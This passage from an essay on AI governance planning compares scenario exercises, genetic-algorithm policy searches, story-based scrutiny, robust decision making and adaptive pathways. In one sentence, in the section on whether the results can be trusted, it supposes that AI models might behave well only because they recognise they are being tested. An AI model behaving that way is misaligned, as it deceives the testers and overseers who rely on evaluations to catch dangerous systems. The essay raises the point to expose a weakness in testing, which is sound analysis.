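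*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the region's drought that year as unexpectedly long and severe. The drought is not evidence for or against the study, because nobody knows how the states would have managed without it. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that following one plan over time can't prove a planning method works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. They also mention the Thames Estuary, where planners used decision trees to work out the order of decisions for dealing with rising seas.

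### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used a simpler stress test to choose AI policies for Europe, relying on expert judgement rather than a computer model.

To build its scenarios, CFG listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine. It treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. Staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. The five main scenarios are Plateau, in which progress slows; Big AI, in which a few companies dominate; Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete for military and economic advantage; Diplomacy, in which a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international cooperation; and Takeoff, in which AI automates its own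 development. Like the Government Office for Science, CFG did not say how likely its scenarios are.

For *AI Preparedness*, seven CFG staff members assessed more than forty policies. They scored each from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, judged how it would perform in each scenario, and said how confident they were in recommending it. They also voted for their ten favourites, and CFG kept twenty policies. For example, CFG rates AI-powered cyber defence as critical in Arms Race and Takeoff, essential in Big AI, important in Diplomacy, and still valuable in Plateau.

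The options can be grouped by what they act on. Research on making models safer fits best under oversight because it acts on the models themselves, although it is not strictly a form of oversight.

| Main programme | CFG's options |
|---|---|
| Oversight (6) | Hire AI experts into government; fund safety science; make models harder to misuse; clarify digital regulation; promote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; develop technology to verify international agreements |
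| Harm detection (0) | None as a main aim |
| Integration (5) | AI-powered cyber defence; tax systems that can survive large job losses; public AI skills and tools for democratic debate; common rules for using AI across the EU; international projects that apply AI to problems such as climate and health |
| Outside the three programmes (9) | Unified capital markets; faster research agencies; zones for building data centres; high-security data centres; protection of Europe's strengths in chipmaking; less dependence on foreign energy, materials and security; industries that AI companies will need; a joint research institution modelled on CERN; partnerships with countries such as Britain and Japan |

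Nearly half the list is industrial policy or diplomacy because CFG was looking for policies that strengthen Europe's strategic position. A government that mainly wanted to reduce harm from AI could use the same scenarios and choose quite different policies. A policy is robust only relative to some measure of success, so officials should check which measure was used to make a list before they borrow it.

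The absence of harm detection is harder to explain. Incident reports would be useful in all five scenarios and would help CFG's own plans for cyber defence and regulation. Hiring experts would help governments notice harm, and one of the integration options includes tools for detecting fake media, but nobody's main job would be to record what goes wrong.

The assessors were supposed to identify scenarios in which a policy could backfire, but the published robustness notes cover how useful each option would be and never describe one as harmful. For instance, CFG calls more computing power critical in the Takeoff scenario, whereas someone who fears a take-off might think more data centres would bring it closer. Outside critics might have objected, but everyone who scored the options worked for the organisation that proposed them.

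CFG also warns governments against picking single items from the list, because many of the options depend on each other. For example, the joint research institution would need the computing power from the new zones. But CFG acknowledges that it scores each option separately. If three options were all necessary and each had an independent 60% chance of adoption, the chance of getting all three would be only about 22%. CFG rates unified capital markets as one of the six most urgent options, but also gives them its lowest rating for political tractability.

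### Searching two billion combinations

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used computer models to look for combinations of measures against three harms that generative AI could cause through the media, namely political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the measures in earlier research. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in just over two billion ways.

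The score for each combination has three parts:

score = *α* × reduction in harm − *β* × cost + *γ* × public support

Barnett and colleagues estimated the reduction in harm by having a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A language model then rated how severe and widespread the harm was in the original and rewritten stories. Barnett and colleagues estimated the costs themselves, and members of the public had rated how strongly they supported each measure. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* reflect how much policymakers care about each part.

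Two billion combinations were too many to score, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random combinations, mixes the ones that score well to make new ones, adds a few random changes, and repeats until the scores stop improving. The result is usually a good combination but not necessarily the best.

When only the reduction in harm counted, the algorithm chose 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When harm and cost counted equally and public support was ignored, it chose three measures, and severity fell by 1.67 points, about 95% of the reduction achieved with 11. When harm, cost and public support all counted equally, it chose only one or two measures, and severity fell by 1.28 points.

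Three measures may have seemed to do almost as much good as 11 partly because of how language models write stories, since a model told to include two or three solutions may write an ending in which they work. Barnett and colleagues say that they measured perceived harm, and that governments would still have to test the measures in other ways. The language model's severity ratings matched people's fairly well on the test stories, with a correlation of 0.79, but this shows that it can predict people's impressions of a story, which may be wrong about what a law would do.

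The study also shows why experts should check the results. When the algorithm ignored cost, two-thirds of its runs included at least one measure that the researchers considered legally or technically infeasible, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

This search looks for the best total score but does not test robustness, because the stories for each harm do not represent different trajectories for AI. Researchers could turn it into a stress test by writing stories set in a slowdown, in continued progress and in a take-off, then looking for combinations that do acceptably well in all of them. At $60–180 per run, paying for the test would be easier than finding evidence that the new stories are realistic.

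### Telling the story of a policy

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project recommends testing a policy by writing a concrete, detailed scenario of how it would play out. Anyone can do this without a computer. The project's own plan for a slowdown, *AI 2040*, is written as such a scenario.

A story about the testing and incident unit might begin with a new model that doubles the number of incidents within a year. The head of the unit asks for 30 more specialists, and the finance ministry agrees. But the best candidates work in industry and need security clearance, which CFG says can take 6 to 18 months. If it takes 18 months, the government would have had to start hiring when incidents reached about 212 a year, roughly a month after the unit opened. The earlier calculation didn't show this because it assumed recruitment takes a year.

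Stories are good at exposing a missing step like this one. They are less useful for judging how often a plan would fail, because each one follows a single path and vivid details can make an unlikely path feel likely. Writers can also invent lucky events that save their own policy from failing. A government could reduce this problem by asking a critic of the policy to continue the story.

### Whether the results can be trusted

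An obvious objection is that nobody has a trustworthy model of AI's effects on society. RAND's analysts had a similar argument in 1982, as a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics challenged the builders of RAND's combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, and the sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

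In robust decision making, an analyst can use an unreliable model to find out which assumptions a plan depends on, as long as nobody treats any single run as a forecast. An early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used 1,611 futures. All of them reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The researchers could still conclude that combining the two policies was robust. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, adds that searching for better predictions can itself be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems like climate change.

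The same approach could work for AI governance. Analysts might use an exploratory model to vary how quickly task length doubles, how far attackers lag behind the leading developers, how long hospitals take to repair their software, and how often tests catch a dangerous model. They could discard any run that failed to reproduce the past few years, then test different mixes of the three programmes in the remaining runs. Where experts disagree about how things work, such as whether a take-off is possible, analysts could run competing models and compare the results.

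This reply is only partly convincing. The Colorado model rests on a century of experience with rivers and dams, but much less is known about how AI systems far more capable than today's would behave. A model also can't reveal a danger that its builders left out. In the testing unit example, a future counts as a success if the unit finishes its tests, even if the AI models behaved well only because they recognised the tests. Simulating more futures would not expose that mistake.

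Kwakkel and colleagues point out that robust decision making leaves the analyst many choices and no direct guidance on how to make them. Two competent teams could therefore recommend different policies. A government could ask two teams with opposing views of AI to work separately, and then investigate why their recommendations differ.

### Futures that nobody included

A set of scenarios may omit the future that matters most. CFG left out the future with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more for preparing policy, and because it wanted to limit the number of scenarios. That is reasonable for a warning exercise, but anyone who used the set to judge restrictions on open models would see the harm they might prevent without seeing a future in which they were unnecessary.

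Yes-or-no factors also hide differences of degree. CFG counts AI research as automated only if AI can make the whole process at least three times as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate for late 2026 is that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. CFG's scheme would treat this the same as no speed-up, but a government may want to respond well before AI reaches the threshold.

Computer searches can cover far more combinations of factors than a group of experts can, but only factors that somebody has listed. Planners can find some of the missing ones by writing down the assumptions a policy can't work without. RAND developed a version of this method for the US Army at the end of the Cold War and called these load-bearing assumptions. The testing unit's load-bearing assumption is that developers will let it test their models before release, and Britain learned in September 2026 that they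 might not.

### Bland advice and blocked plans

Critics might also say that policies chosen to suit every future are bound to be bland, like hiring experts or funding safety research, which hardly anyone opposes. CFG says it preferred robust and politically feasible options to ones that suit a single scenario or face strong opposition. Its method would therefore tend to exclude a halt to AI training or a strict licensing system, even though one of these might be the most important policy if a take-off began.

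Bland policies can still be worth adopting, as CAISI's small budget suggests, and some of CFG's options would be very hard to carry out. But the objection is right that a government shouldn't adopt only bland policies. With adaptive pathways, it can prepare a drastic measure and specify in advance what evidence would trigger it.

Politicians may refuse to act when that evidence appears. A finance ministry can reject the request for 30 specialists even after incidents pass the trigger, and AI companies can argue about what counts as an incident. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI even though the law already set the dates. Governments can also run out of acceptable steps, as the states that share the Colorado River might if its flow declined severely.

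A legislature can make inaction harder by approving the money and powers for a planned change when it sets up a programme, so that the change takes effect unless politicians vote to stop it. It can also have an independent body measure the signposts, so that neither the companies nor the ministry controls the results. Sarma and colleagues are wary of fully automatic responses, but their caution applies more to a ban on training new models than to hiring 30 specialists. It makes sense to let the hiring go ahead automatically and require a vote on the ban.
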